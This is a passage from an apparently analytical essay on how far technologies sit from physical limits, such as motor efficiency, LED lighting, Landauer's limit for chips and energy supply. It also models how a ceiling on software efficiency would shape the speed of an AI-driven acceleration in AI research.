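A direct test would measure the quality of everything researchers try, including the failures, and then examine the gaps between the best few per cent of results. In a Pareto pool, these gaps grow in proportion to the quality of the results. In an exponential pool, they stay about the same size however good the results are, and near a ceiling they shrink. Companies that screen drugs and stations that breed crops may already have suitable data. Results that beat all earlier ones would be too few to use alone,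 since there are only about seven between the thousandth draw and the millionth.

Whether a search runs out can depend on the units used to measure quality. Suppose quality in the even pool is the fraction of the time a machine works. Going from 99.9% to 99.9999% improves quality by only 0.1%, but it cuts downtime by a factor of a thousand. If quality is instead measured as working time per hour of downtime, the same pool has a Pareto tail. The first measure is probably better for an office printer and the second for an aircraft engine.

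Even perfect records can't show what lies beyond the best result so far. Suppose the Pareto pool with an exponent of 2 stops at 10,000 because physics allows nothing better. In 99 cases out of 100, a million draws from the same pool without a limit would all fall below 10,000, and they would then look exactly like draws from the limited pool. After a billion draws, the best result would be about 10,000 with the limit and 56,000 without it.

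## How far today's technology is from physical limits

Engineers can sometimes use physics to calculate how well a motor or a computer chip could perform without building it. Comparing that limit with today's machines shows how much they could still improve, which we can't learn from records of past searches.

### Ordinary machines

In *Technical limits for energy conversion efficiency*, Paoli and Cullen (2019) compared the current efficiency of the main machines that turn fuel or electricity into motion, heat, cooling and light with their technical limits. They allowed for losses that no design can avoid, such as some friction, and ignored cost. For electric motors, they examined each loss separately. A different type of rotor would remove one loss, and a core made of metal without a crystal structure would more than halve another.

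*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates the limit on energy efficiency for today's kind of chip and compares it with Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip at the time.

The table lists these figures alongside some rougher ones. For the machines Paoli and Cullen studied, "today" means the most efficient model on sale when they wrote.

| Technology | Today | Limit | Headroom | Source |
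|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio messages | Speed of light | Speed of light | None | Vinding |
| Industrial electric motors | 96.8% | About 98% | 1.01 times | Paoli and Cullen |
| Pumps and power lines | About 90% | 100% | 1.1 times | Rough estimate |
| Gas boilers in buildings | 93% | 101% | 1.1 times | Paoli and Cullen |
| Jet engines | 41% | 54–58% | 1.3–1.4 times | Paoli and Cullen |
| Petrol car engines | 36.5% | 56–62% | 1.5–1.7 times | Paoli and Cullen |
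| LED lamps (lumens per watt) | 107 | 284–350 | 2.7–3.3 times | Paoli and Cullen |
| Heat pumps (heat per unit of electricity) | 4 | 30 | About 7 times | Sandberg |
| Crops (sunlight to food) | 0.1% | About 5% | About 50 times | Rough estimate |
| Rock crushing | 1% | 100% | 100 times | Rough estimate |
| AI chips (trillion operations per joule) | 1.4 | 290 | 207 times | Ho and colleagues |

How much room is left for improvement depends on whether we consider a single machine or the whole system it belongs to. A gas boiler turns about 93% of its fuel's energy into hot water, by the usual measure, which leaves out the heat that a good boiler recovers from steam. But burning gas to warm water wastes most of the gas's ability to do mechanical work, which physicists call exergy. Measured by exergy, a home boiler is only about 15% efficient, which leaves room for nearly a sevenfold gain. No boiler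 could deliver that gain, but a power station and a heat pump together could deliver part of it. Thicker walls in the house would also save energy, without any improvement to the heating equipment.

The sevenfold figure for heat pumps is generous in a different way, because it assumes a machine with no losses. An air conditioner is a heat pump used for cooling. Paoli and Cullen put its practical limit at 9 to 11 units of cooling per unit of electricity, and the best model on sale already provided 8.5. The operating conditions differ, so the two limits aren't directly comparable, but a heat pump of reasonable size probably can't achieve much of the sevenfold improvement.

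Switching to a new technology doesn't always get around a physical limit. Lighting became more efficient with each switch, from candles to gas lamps, light bulbs and then LEDs. But the physicist Murphy points out in *Limits to economic growth* that LEDs are already within a factor of three of the most white light that any device could produce from a watt. If efficiency kept improving tenfold per century, it would reach that limit before 2100.

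Paoli and Cullen also calculated that the United Kingdom's homes, vehicles and factories would need 25% less energy if every boiler, engine, motor and lamp ran at its limit. Buying the best machines already on sale would save 16%, so nearly two thirds of the benefit requires no research. They reject a much larger figure for the world, 85%, because it ignores losses that real machines can't avoid. That figure comes from a line of work that began with *Theoretical efficiency limits in energy conversion devices* (Cullen and Allwood, 2010).

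Brockway of the University of Leeds finds that Britain's exergy efficiency has risen from 9% to 15%, and argues that rich countries are approaching a peak as car engines and steelmaking near their technical limits. Paoli and Cullen's figures support this for motors and boilers but not for cars. The average petrol car turned only 15 to 23% of its fuel's energy into motion, so its efficiency could roughly triple.

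### Landauer's limit and computer chips

Computing has much more headroom than these machines. The usual yardstick is Landauer's limit, named after the physicist Rolf Landauer, which sets the least energy a computer must turn into heat when it erases one bit of information. A bit that has just been reset to 0 could previously have been either 0 or 1. The information about which it was can't simply vanish, so it passes into the surroundings as heat. The minimum is:

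E = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the absolute temperature. At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, the result is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule could erase 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits.

Forethought converts this into floating-point operations (FLOP), the additions and multiplications that AI models perform. Each operation on 8-bit numbers takes in two numbers and outputs one, so it loses eight bits, or ten with a small allowance for intermediate steps. At ten bits per operation, one joule could power about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations, compared with about 10¹³ on today's chips. That is a factor of 3.5 million, or 6.5 orders of magnitude, which Forethought rounds to six.

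Other writers use the same limit and get very different answers, because they compare it with different things:

- *Photons = Tokens* (2026) puts the energy of one switch of a logic gate, the basic component of a chip, at three to six orders of magnitude above the limit.
- *More than MACs* (2025) gives about ten for the most efficient computers. Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, lists the supercomputer El Capitan at 5.9 × 10¹⁰ operations per joule, which produces the same answer if one 64-bit operation counts as a single erased bit.
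- *Photons = Tokens* also gives 19 to 20 for producing a token, which is a word or part of one. That figure counts nearly all of the trillion or so operations behind each token as waste.

Forethought's choice is the most sensible of these for forecasting, since it compares like with like. But its figure of ten bits per operation is a guess about an ideal machine, and real circuits need far more. Ho and colleagues begin with a 4-bit multiplier, which has about 300 transistors, and assume that a tenth of them switch during each operation. With the control circuits a real chip needs, the number could reach 3,000. Each switch also needs ten to a hundred times Landauer's minimum energy to store a bit reliably.

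Wires use even more energy than transistors. Sending one bit across a modern chip takes about 600 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules), four times as much as a 16-bit operation. Thinner wires don't help much, and the energy needed to charge a centimetre of wire at a given voltage has barely changed since 2007. Shorter wires and lower voltages would help, but below about 0.1 volts the chip would make so many errors that correcting them would probably cancel the energy savings.

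Overall, Ho and colleagues give even odds that chips of the present kind will stop improving in energy efficiency before they gain a factor of 207. Their estimate is uncertain by about a factor of five in each direction, so the possible improvement could easily be 40-fold or 1,000-fold. Newer chips have achieved little of it. Sharma lists peak figures of 40 trillion 4-bit operations per joule for Nvidia's B200 chip and 25 trillion for its 2026 successor. The estimated limit for 4-bit operations is still 120 to 190 times higher than these figures.

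Reaching Landauer's limit would take another four orders of magnitude in energy efficiency and a different kind of hardware. Sharma's estimates for the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts, range from 5 × 10¹³ to 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. The upper figure is about the same as Ho and colleagues' limit for 4-bit chips, so the brain provides no evidence that hardware can be much more efficient than that. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) treats limits on the scale of Landauer's as conceptual yardsticks.

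Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information, so it isn't an absolute ceiling on computing efficiency. A reversible computer, which keeps enough information to run its calculations backwards, could in principle use less energy. Nobody knows whether such a machine would be practical.

### Better software and more chips

Better chips are one of three ways to increase effective compute in Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*. The others are better software and more chips. Their estimate for software compares the computing needed to train an AI with the computing a human brain does while it learns:

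1. The brain performs perhaps 10¹⁵ operations a second. Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so a human learns with about 10²⁴ operations.
2. Suppose developers need 10²⁹ operations to train the first AI that matches top human experts. Human learning is then 100,000 times more efficient, a gap of five orders of magnitude.
3. Software could also learn more efficiently than the brain does, by another four to ten orders of magnitude.

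The total is 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12. The paper's summary gives 13, but its main text, its combined totals and Forethought's separate note on physical limits all use 12.

The gap in the second step depends heavily on how many operations the brain performs per second, which is uncertain. Sharma reports estimates of up to 10¹⁷. At the highest estimate, human learning takes 10²⁶ operations, the gap shrinks from five orders of magnitude to three, and the midpoint falls from 12 to 10.

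The third step comes from Davidson and Houlden, who multiplied guesses about seven possible improvements. The largest is more training. A brain has about 10¹⁴ connections but takes in only about a billion pieces of data in 30 years, whereas a common rule for language models is to use 20 pieces of data per connection. If that rule applied to brains, more data could make learning 10 to 100,000 times more efficient. Better teaching material might multiply efficiency by another 3 to 300, and a better learning algorithm by 3 to 30.

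Multiplying the seven lowest guesses gives about 7,000, or roughly four orders of magnitude. Multiplying the highest gives about 90 trillion, or roughly 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden cut the upper figure to ten orders of magnitude because 14 seemed extremely high and some of the improvements might overlap. In a discussion of the paper, Davidson said the guesses came from interviews and called the resulting limits especially speculative. The largest measured gain in training efficiency that he and Houlden could find was two orders of magnitude over three years.

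The estimate refers to how much more capable AI could become with a fixed amount of computing. It doesn't mean that developers could train the same AI with a trillionth of the computing. That would take 10¹⁷ operations, which an H100 performs in less than two minutes. Davidson and Houlden expect much less room to reduce the computing needed to train the same AI.

The estimate for more chips is based on energy. AI uses 0.1 to 0.3% of the world's electricity, and Forethought supposes that its share could rise a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could raise total energy use about 3,000-fold. Together, these would give AI 300,000 times as much energy, an increase of slightly more than five orders of magnitude. If the world now uses 18 trillion watts, as Murphy estimates, the 3,000-fold increase would require almost a third of the sunlight that reaches Earth, which is physically possible but might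 conflict with farming.

Capturing all the energy the Sun emits would add nine more orders of magnitude. Sharma's figures imply that the Sun's output is 19 trillion times present human energy use, so nine is a slightly conservative estimate. The next table shows which parts of all these estimates rest on physics and which rest on judgement.

| Improvement | Orders of magnitude | Basis |
|---|---|---|
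| Software, up to human learning efficiency | 5 | Judgement about the brain and a future training run |
| Software, beyond the brain | 4–10 | Judgement |
| Chips of the present kind | 2 | Engineering model based on measurements |
| Chips near Landauer's limit | 4 more | Physics for energy per erased bit, judgement for bits per operation |
| More chips, powered on Earth | 5 | Physics for the sunlight, judgement for the share AI could use |
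| More chips, powered by the whole Sun | 9 more | Physics for the Sun's output, judgement that anyone could capture it |

Adding 12 for software brings the total headroom to 23 orders of magnitude using energy captured on Earth and 32 using all of the Sun's energy. By comparison, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) conservatively forecasts that effective training compute will rise by seven orders of magnitude in a decade, four from hardware and three from software. Even if software headroom were six orders of magnitude, half the central estimate, the decade's software progress would use only half of it.

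### How long growth could continue

World energy use has typically grown by 2 to 3% a year for the past century. Murphy assumes 2.3%, which multiplies energy use by ten every century. At that rate, in just over 400 years people would need more power than reaches Earth as sunlight. In 1,300 years they would need more than the Sun's entire output, and in 2,400 years more than the output of all the stars in the Milky Way. They couldn't collect the galaxy's output by then, because light takes 100,000 years to cross it.

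Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat that the planet has to radiate into space, so energy use on Earth would be limited even with fusion or another new energy source. After about 400 years of growth in energy use, human activity would produce as much heat as Earth absorbs from the Sun. Radiation increases with the fourth power of absolute temperature, so doubling the heat would raise Earth's absolute temperature by 19%. With Murphy's allowance for greenhouse gases, the average surface temperature would be about 63°C, and within a few more decades water would boil.

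The economy could keep growing after energy use stops growing, by producing more things that need little energy. If energy use levelled off when half of the economy depended on physical resources, and output kept growing tenfold per century, the physical part would shrink to 5% of output after 100 years and 0.5% after 200. Murphy finds this absurd, because food and energy would be almost free and one person could buy them all and raise the price. If the physical share could never fall below a quarter, output could at most double after energy use levelled off.

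Murphy admits that the quarter is arbitrary. Food has already become a small part of rich economies without anyone buying the whole supply, because many farmers compete to sell it. But farmers also grew far more food as food's share of the economy shrank, so Murphy's argument is more convincing for an essential resource whose supply can't grow.

Hanson applies a similar argument to economic value. In a passage quoted by Econlib (2009), he predicts that people will "eventually learn everything worth knowing about how to arrange atoms", which amounts to a technological ceiling. *Limits to growth* (Hanson, 2009) makes the atom calculation described earlier for 10,000 years of growth instead of 3,000. The economy would grow by a factor of 10²⁰⁰, and each of the galaxy's roughly 10⁷⁰ atoms would have to support the equivalent of 10¹⁴⁰ people.

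In *Robin's Atoms* (Econlib, 2009), the economist Bryan Caplan objected that a single person in a perfect virtual world could have anything they imagined, and might therefore be infinitely richer than anyone today. Hanson doubts that virtual experiences, however enjoyable, could be worth so much. No physical law fixes how much value an atom can provide, so physics can't settle the disagreement. The essay *This Can't Go On* uses a version of the same calculation, which its author conceded in the comments is an intuition pump, not an airtight argument.

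One commenter suggested a firmer limit, the Bekenstein bound, which caps the information that a region of a given size and energy can hold. For Earth it is about 10⁷⁵ bits. An economy that needed information in proportion to its output would reach the bound after about 8,700 years of 2% growth, even if it started with a single bit. Virtual worlds run on physical hardware, so the bound applies to them too. Caplan could still reply that the value of each bit might rise forever, but a human brain can distinguish only a finite number of experiences.

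None of these limits is close. Energy use would grow ten-thousandfold over Murphy's 400 years. Vinding cites a calculation by the physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman that computing power can keep doubling every two years for at most 600 years, or 300 doublings, even if civilisation expands at the speed of light.

Physical limits are also a poor guide to how fast the economy could approach them. Hanson expects the economy to start doubling every 7 to 16 days at some point this century, extrapolating from earlier accelerations. At that pace, the 200 or so doublings before each atom has to support one person would take less than nine years.

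### Why physical headroom is not economic value

A large improvement in something cheap saves little money. If an input makes up a share s of total cost and becomes k times more efficient, the total cost falls to this fraction of its old level:

1 − s + s/k

Ho and colleagues give the example of an H100, which cost about $30,000 in 2023 and would use about $3,000 of electricity over five years. Making the chip ten times more efficient would cut the total cost by only 8%, and making it 207 times more efficient would cut it by 9%. The gains beyond tenfold, which are almost all the physical headroom in the table, would therefore save only one more percentage point.

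The same headroom would be worth much more if chips became cheap. If an H100 cost $300, electricity would account for 91% of the total cost, and a tenfold gain in energy efficiency would cut that total by 82%. Efficient chips are also worth more to companies that can't get enough electricity, because they can run more chips on the power they have. The value of headroom in one technology can therefore depend on progress in another.

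People may also use more of something when it becomes cheaper. According to *Photons = Tokens*, every tenfold fall in the cost of AI expands its market more than tenfold, so total energy use rises. This effect is usually much weaker for ordinary machines. Paoli and Cullen report that in rich countries extra use generally cancels less than 30% of the energy that efficiency saves. Companies may find many new uses for cheaper AI, whereas a household with better lamps doesn't want ten times as much light.

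Some of the headroom could be used without new discoveries, by devoting more of the existing energy supply to computing. Sharma calculates that today's entire energy supply, running today's chips, could support about 2 × 10²⁵ operations a second, roughly 2,000 to 11,000 times the computing available for AI in 2024. People don't use all their energy this way because they also need it for food, heating and transport.

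Other technologies may be physically possible but never worth building. More efficient boilers and air conditioners need larger heat exchangers, for instance, and at some point the extra metal costs more than the energy it saves. Capturing the Sun's whole output would violate no law of physics, but that doesn't mean anyone would pay for it. To show how well physics can predict what is possible, Epoch AI notes that Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could go fast enough for space travel, 41 years before one reached space. But more than a century after his calculation, fewer than a thousand people have been to space, mainly because it costs so much.

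## What a ceiling would do to AI-driven AI research

Physical limits show how far a technology can improve, but not how quickly people will improve it. In AI research, each improvement could speed up the next, because better AI can do more of the research. This could produce an intelligence explosion that continues until progress reaches a ceiling. A higher ceiling would let progress accelerate for longer.

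### How the feedback works

Most models of an intelligence explosion apply the equation for the growth of ideas, dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β), to AI itself. A becomes the efficiency of AI software, and L becomes research labour. As before, λ reflects duplication among researchers, and β reflects how quickly further gains get harder to find. Ord explains how the feedback arises if AI does all the research:

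1. AI labour equals computing power, C, multiplied by software efficiency, so L = C × A. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers.
2. Putting C × A in place of L gives dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β).
3. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, δ C^λ A^(λ−β).

With a fixed stock of chips, A^(λ−β) is the only part of that growth rate that changes, so growth speeds up as the software improves if λ is greater than β. Economists usually express this condition as a ratio, r = λ/β, which they call the returns to research effort. If r is above 1, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before. If r is exactly 1, each doubling takes the same time, and if r is below 1, each takes longer, even though AI does all the research.

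Ord uses the letter r for a different quantity, the exponent 1 + λ − β. Calling that exponent p avoids confusion. Both r and p equal 1 when progress neither speeds up nor slows down, but otherwise they differ. For instance, if λ is 0.75 and β is 0.5, r is 1.5 and p is 1.25.

The ratio of λ to β determines whether progress accelerates, and the difference between them determines how sharply. With the same numbers, every doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.25, or about 1.19, so each doubling takes 84% as long as the one before.

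### Estimates of the returns to research

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025) estimated r from historical data for three subfields of AI research, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9. These estimates are the main evidence on diminishing returns in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) had already argued that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. The lowest estimate comes from a study of computer chess by Ege Erdil and colleagues (2024). The table uses figures that Tadepalli collected.

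| Source | Basis | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Tadepalli | Efficiency of language and vision models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | None given | 1–4 |

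Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges include values below 1. Ho and Whitfill's third subfield has an even wider range, from 0.38 to 2.71. The sources also overlap, since Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth are among Chan's co-authors.

Chan and colleagues calculate that, with such returns, each doubling of efficiency would take about 76% as long as the last, using the averages across Ho and Whitfill's three subfields (λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01). If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace, progress would be ten times faster than today after about 17 months.

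This calculation is cautious in one respect, because it starts from today's pace. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computing power could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers, if expert-level AI needs no more computing power than today's systems. Leading AI companies now employ thousands of researchers, so full automation could bring a sudden jump in speed before the feedback adds anything.

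A λ of 1.40 is suspiciously high, however. In the standard model λ can't exceed 1, because a second researcher adds at most as much as the first. A value of 1.40 would mean that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times faster. Part of the progress may have come from something else that grew over the same years, such as computing power.

The difference matters even if r is right. Suppose λ is really 0.75 and r stays at about 1.4, which makes β about 0.54. A tenfold speed-up would then take about two and a half years instead of one and a half. It would also need much more headroom, because software would have to become about 60,000 times more efficient, compared with about 360 times under Chan and colleagues' numbers.

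### Whether computing power would hold research back

The estimates of r assume that research depends only on labour, but AI developers also need computing power to test their ideas. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) examined this problem. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Better software wouldn't solve the problem, because it makes the experiments and the training runs more efficient by the same factor.

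Nobody knows whether experiments have to grow in this way. Small experiments sometimes give little idea of what will work at large scale. But researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and AI researchers might find better ways to do so.

A related objection is that past gains in software depended on growing computing power. Tadepalli cites research by Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025), who accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes that help more at larger scales contributed a factor of 2,700, and only a factor of about 2.6 was independent of scale. If only the scale-independent gains counted, efficiency would have grown by about 9% a year, and Tadepalli's estimate of r would fall from 1.07 to about 0.1.

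That figure is probably too low. If developers' stock of chips stopped growing, they would still have the many chips they already owned, and could keep looking for software that works well at that scale. Most estimates of r also omit improvements that developers make after a model's main training. Better AI may also be worth more than extra copies, since many mediocre researchers can't always replace a brilliant one. Still, the objection is a good reason to doubt that an r measured while computing power was growing quickly would hold if that growth stopped.

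### Adding a ceiling to the feedback

Even if r is above 1 today, it can't stay there forever. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) uses world population as a warning, citing a well-known 1960 model in which population grew ever faster until it became infinite in 2026. Population did rise from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, but in 2019 the United Nations projected that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

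Thorstad also argues that even slowly diminishing returns would compound into a serious obstacle over many rounds of self-improvement. The growth equation already includes diminishing returns through β, and progress still accelerates as long as r exceeds 1. The argument is stronger as a warning against assuming that r is constant. Researchers have measured r over a limited stretch of progress, and an explosion might require it to hold over dozens of further doublings.

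Chan and colleagues accept that computational and physical limits must eventually push r below 1, but say it is uncertain how much progress will come first. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, also expect friction to turn very rapid growth into an S-curve, but say it is unknown at what point this would happen.

A worked example shows how much depends on that point. Suppose λ is 0.75, β is 0.5 and the number of chips is fixed. The ceiling on software efficiency is either ten doublings away (about a thousandfold) or 43 doublings away (13 orders of magnitude). The larger figure is the higher of two estimates of software headroom in Davidson and colleagues.

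If a ceiling doesn't slow progress until software reaches it, reaching the near ceiling takes about 5.2 times as long as the first doubling, and reaching the far ceiling takes about 6.3 times as long. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, that is 23 and 28 months. Software at the far ceiling is more than eight billion times as efficient as software at the near one, but the extra 33 doublings take only five months because progress is so fast by then.

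Progress might instead slow gradually. The table shows the peak speed of progress under three kinds of slowdown, relative to its speed when AI takes over the research.

| How the ceiling takes effect | Top speed, ceiling 10 doublings away | Top speed, ceiling 43 doublings away |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stops abruptly at the ceiling | 5.7 times | 1,700 times |
| Growth is multiplied by 1 − A/ceiling | 3 times | 920 times |
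| Growth is multiplied by the fraction of doublings left | 1.2 times | 85 times |

The second row uses the simplest damping from the S-curve models, which has little effect until efficiency is close to the ceiling. In the third row, the damping already halves growth when half the doublings remain. With the near ceiling, this cancels almost all the acceleration, so the first nine doublings take nearly as long as they would at the starting speed. With the far ceiling, progress still becomes 85 times faster.

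In the third row, progress stops accelerating when software is about 55 times less efficient than the ceiling allows, however high the ceiling is. If AI took over research when less than a 55-fold improvement was left, progress would slow from the start, even though λ/β is 1.5.

No one has measured which pattern AI software follows. The third is plausible if progress comes from many separate sources that run out at different times. Growth would slow as each of the seven improvements in Davidson and Houlden's estimate of headroom ran out, so the slowdown would start long before the last one did. Repeated estimates of r could detect this slowdown, but only if they became much more precise than those in the table above.

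Davidson and colleagues translate headroom into ability using the recent trend, in which a thousandfold increase in effective compute has produced one jump of the size that separated GPT-3 from GPT-4. If that continues, software could provide one more such jump before reaching the near ceiling, or a little over four before reaching the far one. They consider it fairly plausible that a rapid software explosion would slow after about three orders of magnitude, which is the near ceiling in the example.

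Progress wouldn't necessarily end there. AI could also design better chips, and robots could eventually build more chip factories. In the past, each doubling of research on hardware yielded about five doublings of computing power per dollar, so Davidson and colleagues think chip design alone is more likely than not to sustain acceleration. Better chips could also make further software improvements possible. But installing new technology in a factory takes months and building a factory takes years, so this second explosion would start slowly.

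### The shortest time around the loop

The fastest speeds in the worked example are unrealistic for reasons unrelated to a ceiling. With an abrupt stop at the far ceiling, the last doubling would take about two hours, but the largest training runs now last three months or more.

Ord therefore distinguishes how much AI improves in each round of self-improvement from how long the round takes, which he calls the generation time. A story by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff illustrates the difference. If computers double in speed after two years, and the AI researchers running on them then work twice as fast, the next doubling takes one year, the next half a year, and so on, so that infinitely many doublings would fit into four years.

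Ord proves that growth can become infinite in a finite time only if the time per round of improvement shrinks towards zero quickly enough. If that time has any minimum, this is impossible, however large the improvement in each round. Ord thinks a minimum is likely. An AI can rewrite the instructions and tools it works with in seconds, but those gains soon run out unless the model itself improves. Better training methods take months to produce gains, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades.

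In the worked example, suppose each round doubles software efficiency and the first takes 4.5 months. The next table shows how long the climb takes if rounds can't become shorter than a certain minimum.

| Shortest possible round | Time to a ceiling 10 doublings away | Time to a ceiling 43 doublings away |
|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 23 months | 28 months |
| 1 month | 23 months | 4.7 years |
| 3 months | 32 months | 11 years |

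A one-month minimum on the length of each round has almost no effect if the ceiling is near, because progress reaches the ceiling at about the same time as rounds reach that minimum. If the ceiling is distant, the same minimum doubles the time it takes to get there and limits progress to 4.5 times its starting speed. Forecasters who expect a distant ceiling therefore have more reason to care about how long each round takes.

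Ord finds a similar course plausible, in which growth speeds up until rounds can't get any shorter, continues exponentially at that faster rate, and levels off near the ceiling. In the example with the one-month minimum, the faster exponential phase lasts 34 doublings with the far ceiling and only one with the near ceiling.

Davidson and colleagues also suggest that effective compute might double at most about once a day, roughly a hundred times the recent pace. Developers can test some improvements to a trained model within a day. Fruit fly populations can double in days, and each new fly has a small brain, which shows that something that computes can be copied quickly. However, a chip factory that worked at that speed would be very different from a fruit fly.

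### Which ceiling AI would reach

Ord lists several kinds of ceiling besides the limits of today's chips, neural networks and training data. The highest is the limit of intelligence itself. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, couldn't predict chaotic systems far into the future, and would lose some unfair games. Below that is the limit on what a given amount of matter and energy can support. The solar system has one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars, and expansion beyond it would be slow.

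The lowest ceiling on the list comes from the AI that starts the process. It might have weaknesses that it can't correct, or its successors might become too complicated to improve. Intelligence explosions that start from different AI systems could therefore end at different levels, which would undermine forecasts that assume any explosion ends in perfect rationality.

A ceiling on efficiency is also different from a ceiling on ability. Much recent progress has come from training AI on mathematics, coding and other problems whose answers a computer can check. Ord points out that even unlimited effective compute might not produce an AI that excels where nobody can check answers cleanly. Ability in those areas could level off while software efficiency could still improve by many orders of magnitude.

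Measurements can mislead in the opposite direction. METR scores AI by the length of the tasks it can complete, so an AI that completed every test task without mistakes would in principle have an infinite score, but it could still lack creativity or the ability to learn on the job. The same AI would score 100% on a test that counted correct answers, and neither score would mean that AI had reached its ceiling.

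### Efficiency and capability as separate limits

The standard equation treats having more AI researchers as equivalent to having better ones. Tadepalli objects that, under this assumption, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model therefore separates progress in efficiency from progress in capability. Efficiency is how much research AI produces per unit of computing power on tasks it can already do, and capability is the share of research tasks it can do at all.

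Neither kind of progress can sustain an explosion alone. If AI needs less compute per task but learns no new tasks, the tasks people still do hold back the rest. If it only learns new tasks, the same chips have to cover more work, and the total amount of research soon stops growing. Each kind has its own version of r, and both must exceed 1.

Efficiency looks weaker than capability. Its estimated return is 1.07, compared with 3.45 for capability, and its return was the lower of the two in 80% of Tadepalli's simulations. In 37% of them, capability improved fast enough for an explosion but efficiency didn't, while the reverse happened in 7%.

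The capability estimate depends on several assumptions. METR's measure of task length has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software. The estimate also assumes that AI masters research tasks in order of length, in which case each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that people still do. Real research may not follow that order, since a short task can require judgement that AI lacks.

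If the efficiency return, r, is 1.07, even a distant ceiling could prevent a large explosion. Suppose λ is 0.75 and growth slows in proportion to the doublings left before the ceiling. With a ceiling 13 orders of magnitude away, progress would never be more than about 9% faster than when AI took over, compared with 85 times faster if r were 1.5. A distant ceiling allows a large explosion only if the returns to research are well above 1 or the ceiling has little effect until AI is close to it.

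A ceiling on capability works differently, because it leaves some tasks permanently to people. The next table uses Tadepalli's formula to calculate the most research a laboratory could do, relative to its human researchers alone, if AI labour were free and unlimited. The middle column assumes that extra work on one task can't make up for missing work on another. The right-hand column uses Tadepalli's main assumption, which allows some substitution between tasks.

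| Share of research tasks AI can do | Most research possible, no substitution | Most research possible, some substitution |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.4 times | 2.2 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 5.9 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 370 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 130,000 times |

The middle column matches an example of Thorstad's. If nine-tenths of a process can go faster and the rest can't, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. Thorstad concludes that a single bottleneck could prevent an intelligence explosion. That holds for an explosion that continues without limit, but even a tenfold increase in research would be a large change. If the automated work could partly substitute for the rest, a laboratory whose AI never mastered the last tenth of the work could do hundreds of times as much research as before. Progress would then slow as ideas got harder to find, with no further growth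 in research to compensate.

Tadepalli's model leaves out computing power for experiments. It also counts superhuman research judgement only as an efficiency gain, although some forecasts of an explosion rely on AI becoming much better than people at choosing what to study. If good judgement replaced many experiments, it could ease the shortage of computing power.

### What laboratories have measured so far

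Chan and colleagues report that Anthropic's AI wrote a few per cent of the company's approved code in January 2025 and more than 80% in May 2026. In March 2026, AI did 1% of the company's research and development with only broad human supervision. By August the figure was 26%. OpenAI uses AI in nearly all parts of the company, but GPT-6 still failed some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

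In November 2026, METR found from Anthropic's internal data that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It concluded that most of the increase probably came from AI's help with research.

A twofold speed-up is evidence against a ceiling so close that extra research achieves nothing. It is little evidence about more distant ceilings, since progress could double in speed well below any ceiling in the worked example. It also doesn't show that an explosion has begun. Chan and colleagues cite a July 2026 analysis which found that automation was not yet helping enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips, though newer systems were probably approaching that point.

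The speed-up could also stop well before AI reaches any ceiling on software. By the formula in the last table, an AI that did 26% of the work and had no effect on the rest could raise research output at most 1.4- to 2.2-fold. But AI also assists with much of the remaining work, so the true limit is higher. Further acceleration depends partly on AI taking over more of that work.

An accelerating trend also wouldn't prove that growth would become infinite at some date. Ord notes that if an AI's measured ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, it would be growing faster than exponentially, but if the pattern continued, its ability would still be finite at every date.

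### Which forecasts a ceiling would change

Forecasts of when AI will automate research depend very little on software's ultimate ceiling, because any ceiling above the level of ability needed for that would leave the date unchanged. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts, and everyone who wrote the update now thinks that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Their main evidence is an estimate of how much AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory.

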